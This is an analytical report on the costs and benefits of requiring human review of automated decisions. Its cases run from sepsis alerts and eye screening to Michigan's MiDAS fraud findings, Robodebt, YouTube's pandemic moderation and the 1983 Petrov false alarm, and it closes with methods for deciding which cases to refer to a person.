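*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of TREWS alerts, published in 2022, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

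The clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Those differences could produce the whole result, as an invented example with two wards shows. Confirming an alert quickly doesn't change a patient's chance of dying in either ward.

| | Patients with sepsis | Confirmed within three hours | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward | 100 | 90 | 12% |
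| Overstretched ward | 100 | 40 | 18% |

Of the 130 patients with a quick confirmation, 18 (13.8 per cent) die. Of the other 70, 12 (17.1 per cent) die. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, even though the delay harmed nobody. Adjusting for the patients' age and illness wouldn't remove it, because ward staffing causes it.

The study could also understate the benefit of speed if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, because the quick group would then start with a higher risk of death. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes more generally that confounding remains possible because nobody randomised the clinicians' response. The study is moderate evidence that a quick response helps, but it can't show how many of the deaths were caused by delay.

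*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in Thailand. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60 per cent under standard care. But the trial compared an alert with no alert, so it doesn't measure how much harm results from waiting for a clinician to confirm one.

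A hospital could remove that wait by letting the software order antibiotics itself, but its patients would then be exposed to the software's errors. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports a test of a different, widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

If the whole 3.3-point difference in the TREWS study came from delay, a system that started treatment by itself, with only 12 per cent of its alerts correct, would prevent about one death for every 250 alerts among patients who would otherwise have waited too long. It would also give antibiotics to about 220 people who didn't have sepsis. Some of them would have side effects, and the extra antibiotic use would encourage resistant bacteria. Some doctors might accept that trade-off, and a more accurate system would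 make it much easier to accept.

### Reading images without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment often prevents blindness if someone finds the damage early, but many patients never have an eye examination. Autonomous systems analyse photographs of the retina and give a diagnosis on the spot, without a doctor's oversight.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, called ACCESS, of 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. One group had an automated eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other group got a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the automated group had completed an examination, compared with 18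 of 82 in the referral group.

This is strong evidence that the automated route gets more people examined. It is weaker evidence about the effect of delay, because the referred patients also had to book and travel to a second appointment, and most of them never went. A human specialist immediately available in the diabetes clinic might have examined nearly everyone too.

In ACCESS, 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal automated result (64 per cent) went on to see an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 per cent of the referral group. But the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, whereas the referred patients had only heard that they should have a check, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a faster result from the effect of bad news.

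A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated that the software had missed no disease and had correctly cleared 78.9 per cent of the healthy patients. Those figures imply that about 15 of the 25 abnormal results were false positives. A false positive does little harm here, because it leads to the same appointment that everyone in the other group needed. The software spared 56 people that appointment. But the trial didn't measure anyone's sight, and one of its authors has a position at Digital Diagnostics, which makes these systems.

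#### A trial that isolates the wait

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda comes closer to measuring the effect of human review. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, software read the retinal photographs of 827 people with diabetes and flagged 275 for referral. The researchers randomly assigned them to hear the result immediately or to receive referral advice only after a person had graded the photographs. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5 per cent went to the referral clinic, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited for the human grading. The group that heard immediately also went sooner.

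Waiting for the grader therefore led to about 12 fewer visits for every 100 people flagged. Wolf and colleagues cite what appears to be the same trial and put the wait at three to five days. An eye hardly changes in that time, so the more likely explanation is that people are easier to persuade while they are still in the clinic. If so, even a short review can do lasting harm when the patient goes home before it ends.

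The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the true effect could be much smaller. The trial also counted visits, and an immediate result may send people to the clinic whom a human grader would not have referred. The protocol *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* avoids this problem by counting only people who actually need a referral. It compares an immediate automated result with a phone call after human grading, typically two to four weeks later, in a planned sample of 2,364 participants.

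*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, pooled six studies and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening as under the usual arrangements, with a plausible range of 1.18 to 3.03. Results varied widely between studies. The effect was largest where clinics had switched from referring everyone to referring only people with signs of disease, and four of the six studies also encouraged patients to attend, so speed was only part of what changed.

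#### Scans that radiologists normally read

Software that reported some scans without a radiologist would also shorten the wait for patients whose scans still needed one. Suppose a radiologist can read 12 scans an hour and 11 arrive each hour, as in the earlier queueing example. If the software clears two of the 11 as normal, the average time from a scan's arrival to the radiologist's report falls from an hour to 20 minutes. A patient with a bleed on the brain would then be diagnosed 40 minutes sooner, on average.

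The risk of this arrangement is that disease goes unnoticed in the scans nobody looks at. The eye trials are a poor guide to that risk, because eye-screening software looks for one disease, while a chest X-ray can show a tumour, a broken rib or a collapsed lung. A false positive leads to another look, but a patient wrongly told that his scan is normal may not come back until he is much sicker.

While radiologists still read every scan, a hospital can measure how often the software wrongly clears one before letting it act alone. If the hospital accepted errors in up to one in 1,000 cleared scans, the rule of thumb would be to drop review only after radiologists had agreed that about 3,000 cleared scans in a row were normal.

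### Waiting for an insurer

Under prior authorisation, an American insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets the insurer's approval in advance. This works like prior approval of an automated decision, except that a doctor made the decision under review.

In the American Medical Association's (AMA) latest survey, 26 per cent of physicians said prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event, such as a patient's hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death. According to Becker's *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (2026), the survey covered 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025, and 82 per cent said prior authorisation at least sometimes led patients to abandon treatment. The AMA's release puts the share reporting delays at 95 per cent, while Becker's puts it at 93 per cent.

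The AMA is an interested party because it campaigns against prior authorisation and represents doctors, who lose time and income to the process. Doctors who are angry about prior authorisation may also be more willing to fill in a survey. Insurers have the opposite interest, so their figures would need the same caution.

Even if every physician answered honestly, their answers wouldn't show how often patients are harmed. A doctor who remembers one seriously harmed patient in 10,000 requests counts the same as one who remembers ten in 100. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the wait had caused the harm. They would seldom notice a benefit, such as a patient avoiding a risky operation because the insurer questioned it.

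The survey is fair evidence that delays are common, but weak evidence of how much harm they do. An insurer could get better evidence by dropping the requirement for a random half of its doctors and comparing their patients' health with that of the other doctors' patients. The comparison would also show how many unnecessary treatments the requirement had stopped.

### Waiting for disability benefits

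The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two programmes for people whose health prevents them from working. State offices make the initial decision. An applicant who is refused can ask a different examiner to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to an appeals council.

Applicants for disability benefits can't easily earn a living while they wait, because they have to show that they are unable to do substantial work. In 2020, work counted as substantial if a person who wasn't blind earned more than $1,260 a month from it. Someone who takes a job to pay the rent may lose the claim.

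SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives average decision times for fiscal year 2025 of 226 days for an initial claim, 241 for a reconsideration and 284 for a hearing. Someone who went through all three would wait about 750 days. SSA has since become faster. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it averaged 195 days for an initial claim and 266 for a hearing, and 852,875 initial claims were still pending.

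#### Deaths and bankruptcies

*Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 109,725 applicants who appealed died before a final decision in fiscal years 2008 to 2019, or about 1.2 per cent of those who appealed. From 2014 to 2019, about 48,000 people, or 1.3 per cent, filed for bankruptcy while they waited.

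The number of deaths is larger when it includes people waiting for an initial decision. The SSA's chief actuary estimated that about 30,000 people died in 2023 with a disability claim or appeal pending, according to *Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, who led the agency when he testified.

In fiscal year 2018, 11,181 people died while waiting for the Social Security Administration to decide their appeals, or 0.72 per cent of those waiting. These figures don't show that waiting caused any of the deaths, because applicants are often seriously ill and the Government Accountability Office had no information on causes of death. Halving the waiting time would have roughly halved the number of people who died while waiting, even if it hadn't extended anyone's life.

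SSA actuaries found that people waiting for a hearing died at about two and a half times the rate of the general population of the same age and sex, but at only about a quarter of the rate of people the agency had recently approved. The agency tends to approve the sickest applicants early, so comparing death rates can't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the illness.

The bankruptcy figures have the same weakness. Over the same six years, about 45,000 people went bankrupt before claiming benefits and another 90,000 after a final decision, so the wait alone can't explain many applicants' money troubles. About half of those who went bankrupt while waiting were eventually refused. A faster answer would have let them make other plans sooner, but it wouldn't have given them an income.

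The loss of income is much better established, because it follows from the rules. GAO found that 49 per cent of people whose appeals had ended got benefits. While they waited, they went without money that the agency later agreed to pay. They may get back pay, which helps with debts but can't undo an eviction. It comes too late for people who die waiting, although relatives can sometimes continue the claim.

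Long waits also discourage some people from applying at all, according to research reported in the Center for Retirement Research's *Long Wait Times Deter Disability Applicants*. Some of them might not have qualified, but counts of people harmed while waiting don't include any who would have.

The 49 per cent is also a reason to keep the appeals. Some applicants may have won because their health had got worse or they had found new evidence, but a process that changes the result for about half of the people who use it is probably correcting many mistakes. The harm comes from how long the appeals take and from the default of paying applicants nothing until the appeals end.

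#### Delay without automation

Most of this waiting is unrelated to reviewing automated decisions. The Social Security inspector general's *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (2025) reports that average processing times in the state offices rose from 121 days in 2019 to 219 in 2023. People made the decisions in both years. Over that period, productivity fell by 21 per cent and the offices lost key technical staff, leaving fewer experienced people to make decisions.

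The backlog therefore measures how much waiting harms claimants, but not how much harm comes from adding human review to a working automated system. If software could decide a claim at once and an official then had to confirm it, the review would add only the time the official took to reach the claim and read it, which might be two days or two months. The agency couldn't save 226 days by abolishing the official's check, because it would first need software good enough to replace the examiner.

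The official figures are still useful to an office considering such a check. They show that a delay of several months leaves many people without money they are entitled to, and that some of them will die before it arrives.

### Moving clear cases to the front

The Social Security Administration (SSA) already uses software to shorten the wait for some of the sickest applicants. SSA's *Fast-Track Processes* describes two schemes that speed up decisions on claims. Quick Disability Determinations uses a predictive model to find initial claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is easy to get. Compassionate Allowances identifies diseases that by definition meet the agency's standard.

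*OIG On Compassionate Allowances And Quick Disability Determinations* (2016) reproduces the inspector general's summary of how the two schemes had worked. A quarter of the approved claimants in the sample had died within three months of applying. At the average processing speed of 2025, the Social Security Administration would still have been working on their claims when they died. The inspector general concluded that the schemes had let the agency pay benefits to such people sooner.

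The evidence that the fast track helps is good, even though nobody assigned claims to it at random, because its purpose is to pay people earlier and the dates show whether it did. The schemes give dying people some income in their last months that a long wait would have taken away, though they probably don't make anyone live longer.

According to the summary, the SSA approved an estimated 76,000 of the fast-tracked claims and refused about 6,000, so the software had a rough error rate of 7 per cent, judged by the examiners' decisions. If the agency had let the software approve these claims outright and left only refusals to people, it would have paid about 6,000 people whom the examiners turned down, but 76,000 others would have got their money without waiting for an examiner. Relying on software in this way is much safer when it can only approve claims than when it is used to accuse people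 of fraud.

A fast track helps only the people whose claims are selected for it. According to GAO's *SSA's Compassionate Allowance Initiative* (2017), the SSA had no formal method for choosing the conditions on its list and relied on advocates to suggest them. A patient with an equally deadly disease but no organised supporters could be left in the ordinary queue, unless the predictive model flagged the claim.

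Recognizing critical cases late also causes harm. In a later report on hearings between 2010 and 2020, GAO compared critical cases, such as those of people in dire financial need, with the rest.

| When staff flagged the case as critical | Median wait for a hearing decision |
|---|---|
| Before it reached the hearing office | 201 days |
| At the hearing office | 351 days |
| Never | 469 days |

Hearing offices start work on flagged cases quickly, but a case flagged late has already spent months in the ordinary queue. Staff at three of the five offices where GAO asked about this said that claimants who were short of money had to document their dire need before they could join the faster queue, although the SSA's policy doesn't require this documentation.

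## When has acting without a human check done more harm?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment office used software to find people it should punish, unlike the Social Security Administration's fast track, which uses software to find people to pay sooner. The state often took a person's money without an official first looking at the case. The office later reversed most of its findings against these people.

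### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the wages employers had reported with the benefits people had claimed. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge described what followed when the two didn't match:

1. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
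2. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said that she hadn't meant to give false information.
3. The agency demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
4. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

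Fraud differs from a mistake in intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. Because of notification errors, many people learned they had been accused only after the deadline to appeal. Some of those who sued said they first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished re-examining the fraud cases in which people had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

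| Who made the fraud finding | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People still cite a higher figure of 93 per cent. It comes from an early check, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

The investigators' cases had about half the error rate, but nobody assigned cases to them at random. They may have received the ones with better evidence, so the table doesn't measure how many errors they prevented. It does show that they let many errors through. Staff could make fraud findings by following the same fixed rules as the computer, and those rules caused errors. Partway through the review of staff-handled cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*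 (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to the agency's practice of spreading a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter, which made it look as if she had worked in weeks when she hadn't. One notice listed $733.45 in wages for every week from early April to late June. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

Automation bias may also have contributed, but an investigator who was alert to it and followed the rules would still have reached the wrong answer.

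A reversed fraud finding didn't always mean that the person was owed money. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages when the employer hadn't supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflect a lack of proof rather than innocence. Even so, treating an honest mistake as fraud could turn a $1,000 overpayment into a demand for $5,000.

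*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years. The agency had separately begun to refund $20.8 million in 2017.

A consultant had advised the agency to have examiners review the software's recommendations. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. The consultant also recommended averaging earnings when better information was missing, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Human review under those conditions might have stopped few of the errors.

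### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt, the government compared those reports with employers' figures from the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered.

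Suppose a shop worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. She earns A$19,500 over the year, an average of A$750 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$750 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would bill her for A$4,225 that she doesn't owe. The government also usually added a 10 per cent penalty.

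A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, before the scheme staff selected about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer would check each file, contact the person and, if the discrepancy remained, require the employer to say exactly what it had paid and when.

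Under Robodebt, the people accused had to find that evidence themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to get people to respond online. In its pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact at all. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

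The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised unlawful debts against more people, about 433,000, and Information Age reports that 526,000 received debt notices. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show which ones, or by how much.

AAP News reports that some people affected by the robodebt scheme went without food or fell deep into debt, and that some died by suicide. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The opening summary of the court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

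Putting the staff back would not alone have fixed the scheme. The department also ran a manual version in 2015, which had the same flaw because staff still relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. The older checks had protected people because officers got evidence from employers, and human review offered little protection without that step.

People at a higher level also failed. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing that proposal. It found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and reported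 that the system's rules reflected the law, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software flags videos that may break the rules, and people normally review many of them before the company decides whether to remove them. Those reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. In March 2020, the company sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic.

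YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that, with fewer reviewers, the company chose to let software remove more videos by itself, even though some harmless ones would be lost. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the figures for the last quarter before the full change and the first quarter after it.

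| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled while reinstatements nearly quadrupled, which is fair evidence that the removals became less accurate. The error rate is unknown because people appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals. By YouTube's own judgement, at least 161,000 removals, or 1.4 per cent, were wrong. Half of the appealed removals were wrong, and if the same were true of all removals, the number would be 5.7 million. The true number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

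The figures also don't isolate the effect of losing the reviewers, because YouTube deliberately accepted more errors in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled. With its old settings, the system might have made fewer mistakes even without reviewers.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing human moderators back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). According to Search Engine Journal's summary, he thought software could find potentially harmful videos but was worse at deciding which to remove. A Financial Times story quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) describes the mistakes as over-censorship of borderline content.

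Mohan also defended the software's speed. According to The Verge's *YouTube brings back more human moderators after AI systems over-censor* (2020), he said that more than half of the removed videos had no views when they came down and more than 80 per cent had fewer than ten. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* gives lower figures of 44 per cent and just over 70 per cent. On either set of figures, many of these videos could have gained viewers while waiting for human review.

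Facebook apparently made the opposite choice and removed less. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reports that Facebook's removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half and its removals of suicide-related content by 79 per cent. Unless people posted much less of it, a lot of dangerous material stayed up. YouTube's experience is good evidence that human review makes removals more accurate, but it is weak evidence that working without review did more harm overall, because nobody has measured the harm that the extra removals prevented.

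### A missile warning in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, he later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The missiles should have landed about 23 minutes after his decision, but none did.

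Waiting was valuable because a launch was irreversible and better information was certain to arrive within half an hour. Suppose Soviet leaders had thought the alarm 90 per cent likely to be real. Suppose also that launching in response to a false alarm does 1,000 units of harm, and that waiting for proof during a real attack does 50, because some Soviet missiles are destroyed on the ground. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from launching at once and 0.9 × 50 = 45 from waiting. On these invented numbers, the leaders should wait unless they are more than 95 per cent sure that the attack is real.

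The answer depends heavily on the 50. If waiting meant losing every missile, a leader who cared about retaliation would feel far more pressure to launch. The Soviet Union could wait because it had arranged its forces so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. A patient in cardiac arrest has no such reserve, so a dispatcher who waits to be certain will act too late to help.

#### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

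The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* gives the popular account that Petrov's decision prevented a mistaken retaliation. Some versions add that he kept the warning from his superiors. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear weapons, disputes much of this in a post for Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), noting that the computer passed such alarms up the chain of command automatically and that at least three more command centres would have assessed this one. He accepts Petrov's own account, however, and thinks Petrov deserves praise for telling his superiors that the alarm was false.

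Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched anything until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, and that an alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. But in a remark quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, said that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

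Podvig's argument is more detailed because it rests on how the Soviet forces were built and on geography that left too little time to launch on warning. Blair's is an untestable judgement about how frightened people behave. The record supports the claim that Petrov made the right call under great pressure and lowered the risk of a dangerous reaction, but it doesn't establish that he alone prevented a war.

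### One mistake, thousands of people

When a rule is wrong, the number of people it harms depends on how fast the system works:

wrong decisions = decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks until someone stops the system.

Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. If a flaw took 13 weeks to find, the old process would have applied it to 5,000 people and the new one to 260,000.

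Slow human review therefore protects people by limiting how many cases a department can pursue, regardless of the reviewer's judgement. At the old pace of about 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed 43 years for the 866,857 cases it planned to pursue, so it would have had to choose the strongest. It might have lost little by doing so, because the Royal Commission thought the files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpaid money.

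Slowing down an automated system helps only if someone uses the time to correct its errors. Newspapers were reporting many of Robodebt's false debt claims by January 2017, about four months after the scheme's full launch, but the Australian government kept using averaged income to calculate debts until November 2019.

A faulty rule also fails the same kind of person every time. An expert report for the Royal Commission, summarised by its author in The Conversation, found that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which many students and part-time or casual workers don't have. An official who tried the system on people with steady jobs would have seen nothing wrong. Rules can also become faulty after launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* examines a later Australian case in which the software wasn't updated when the law on cancelling job seekers' payments changed.

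These systems also relied on the people affected to find the errors. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 of nearly 68,000 fraud findings, or about 7 per cent. The agency later reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the low number of appeals was poor evidence of accuracy. A legal right to human review is of little use to people who don't know there is a decision to contest, or who can't work out how the agency calculated the debt.

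### Which cases needed prior approval?

In Michigan, waiting would have cost very little. If an official's check delayed the recovery of a $4,700 overpayment by six months, the state would lose about $118 at 5 per cent annual interest. A wrongful penalty of four times the overpayment would cost the claimant $18,800. Leaving aside the official's pay, the check would be worthwhile if it prevented more than one wrongful penalty in 160 cases. The agency eventually reversed 85 per cent of the computer's findings.

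A finding of fraud also requires a judgement about intent, so requiring prior human approval for those findings was justified. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. For ordinary overpayments, the state could have used accurate weekly wage data to automate repayment requests without accusing anyone of fraud.

Prior approval would not have been enough by itself, given the investigators' 44 per cent. Testing a random sample of 20 of the computer's findings would have exposed the problem with little effort, provided the testers looked for evidence of intent instead of reapplying the rules. About 17 of the 20 would have been findings that the agency later had to reverse. Appeals were a poor substitute, because many notices arrived late or not at all and the queue for a judge was long. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015,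 according to FOX 17 (2016).

Robodebt needed a lawful method more than it needed an official's approval of each debt. If the government had followed its lawyers' advice, it would have had to drop averaging or ask parliament to change the law. The department could also have caught the flaw through testing. It had thousands of old files in which employers had stated what they paid and when, and it could have compared the debts calculated from those records with the ones averaging would have produced.

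Tribunal members repeatedly ruled on appeal that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, but the department corrected only the cases under appeal. It didn't challenge the rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish them. An appeal protects people who never file one only if the agency applies the result to every similar case. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also wanted the rules behind automated decisions open to independent experts.

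YouTube didn't need a person to approve every removal, because it can restore a video. During the pandemic, it limited the damage from errors by adding staff to handle appeals. It also generally issued strikes, penalties that can lead to a creator losing their channel, only after a person had reviewed the video. Removing first and reviewing later makes sense for videos that could endanger children, but the case for human review first is stronger for borderline videos about politics or health, where the software errs more often. The approach also depends on a working appeals process. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter of 2020, so a wrongly removed post had little chance of being restored.

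Every nuclear launch needs prior human approval. Testing had not removed the fault in the Soviet warning system, and missiles launched because of it could not have been recalled on appeal.

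## How can people keep control without holding up urgent decisions?

Michigan could have waited for an official to review the case before taking anyone's tax refund, but a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a remote expert. Many services fall between these extremes and can shorten the wait by sending fewer cases to a person or by changing when the person acts.

### Which cases to send to a person

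Under Chow's rule, a system refers a case to a person when the expected harm from its own error exceeds the harm from referring the case. The rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

Suppose referring a case to a person does one-fifth as much harm as an error. The system should decide alone only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure for a yes-or-no decision. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80 per cent, answers "no" when it is below 20 per cent, and refers everything in between.

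This range narrows when the answer takes longer, as with the leak detector. If waiting raises the harm from a referral to 0.4, the system should refer only cases between 40 and 60 per cent.

Chow's rule works only if the system accurately estimates its chance of being wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data, as most are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues asked a small language model each medical exam question 20 times and used the agreement among its answers as a confidence score. When all 20 answers agreed, the model was right only 79 per cent of the time. A clinic that treated the score as the probability of a correct answer would have sent none of those questions to a doctor.

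The rule also ignores that the reviewer is better at some cases than others. Learning-to-defer methods estimate the system's accuracy and also use records of the reviewer's past decisions to estimate hers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors are equally bad and referral itself has no downside, the system should defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right.

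This can reverse the choice that Chow's rule would make at a referral cost of 0.2:

| Chance the system is right | Chance the reviewer is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Refer | Decide alone |
| 90% | 97% | Decide alone | Refer |

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. Their software counts the cases a reviewer has handled and considers how tired she is likely to be when deciding whether to send her another. It made more accurate decisions than methods that assume constant performance, but the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed a curve the researchers had chosen.

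### A test on river temperatures

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested referral rules on a stretch of the Columbia River where water above 18°C can harm salmon. The software used weather and river flow to judge whether the water was too warm each day, and could refer the decision to an expert. The main scenario assigned penalties of 1 for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day.

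Because misses cost so much, the calculation set the threshold for review at a 1 per cent chance of error for a "safe" day and 33 per cent for a "warm" day. Yu and colleagues then varied the cost of a miss, assuming an expert who never erred.

| Cost of a missed warm day | Effect of review on the average daily cost |
|---|---|
| 5 | Slightly higher: 0.275 with review, 0.268 without |
| 10 | 19.2% lower |
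| 100 | 78.4% lower |

Nearly all of the 78 per cent saving was available without a reviewer. The software without review gave a warning only when a warm day was more likely than not, even though a miss cost 33 times as much as a false alarm. Letting it warn at a lower probability reduced the daily cost to 0.596, compared with 0.567 when the new referral method added the expert. Chow's rule reduced the cost further, to 0.416, and referred fewer days to the expert. A service should therefore adjust its software's warning threshold before concluding that it needs a reviewer.

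Review by an imperfect expert could lower accuracy. The software alone was right on 92.7 per cent of days. Adding a simulated reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time reduced that to 91.3 per cent, while one who was right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6 per cent. To improve accuracy, the reviewer had to be right more than 93.05 per cent of the time, which was the software's own accuracy on the days it referred for review. This threshold was high because the method referred days on which a mistake would be serious, and the software was usually right about those days.

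Yu and colleagues chose the costs for illustration, and their simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on easy and difficult days. Real experts' error rates probably vary with difficulty, so the break-even point for another service could be quite different.

The software also had a check for unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers moved the software to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34 to 83 per cent of days, the check sent every day's decision to the expert. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the expert made no mistakes and had unlimited time. If unfamiliar conditions arrived everywhere at once, the check would send reviewers more decisions than they could handle.

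### When reviewers are scarce

Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is about four million posts per reviewer each month. Reviewing a post does no good once people have stopped looking at it. Lykouris and Weng argue that a fixed cut-off for referral wastes reviewers' time on quiet days and overloads them on busy ones. Under their alternative, a post joins the queue only if the harm that review could prevent outweighs the delay it would add for other posts.

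Saketos and colleagues add the length of the queue to Chow's rule. In their experiments an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round, a round being the time in which one new case arrives. The experts finish a case in 35 per cent of rounds. Ignoring the effect on later arrivals,

cost of referral = 0.25 + 0.03 × expected number of rounds spent waiting.

With an empty queue, the expected wait is about 1.9 rounds, so the loss from a referral is 0.31. With five cases ahead, the wait is about 16 rounds and the loss is 0.73. The system would therefore refer a case with an even chance of error if the queue were empty, but decide it alone if five cases were ahead.

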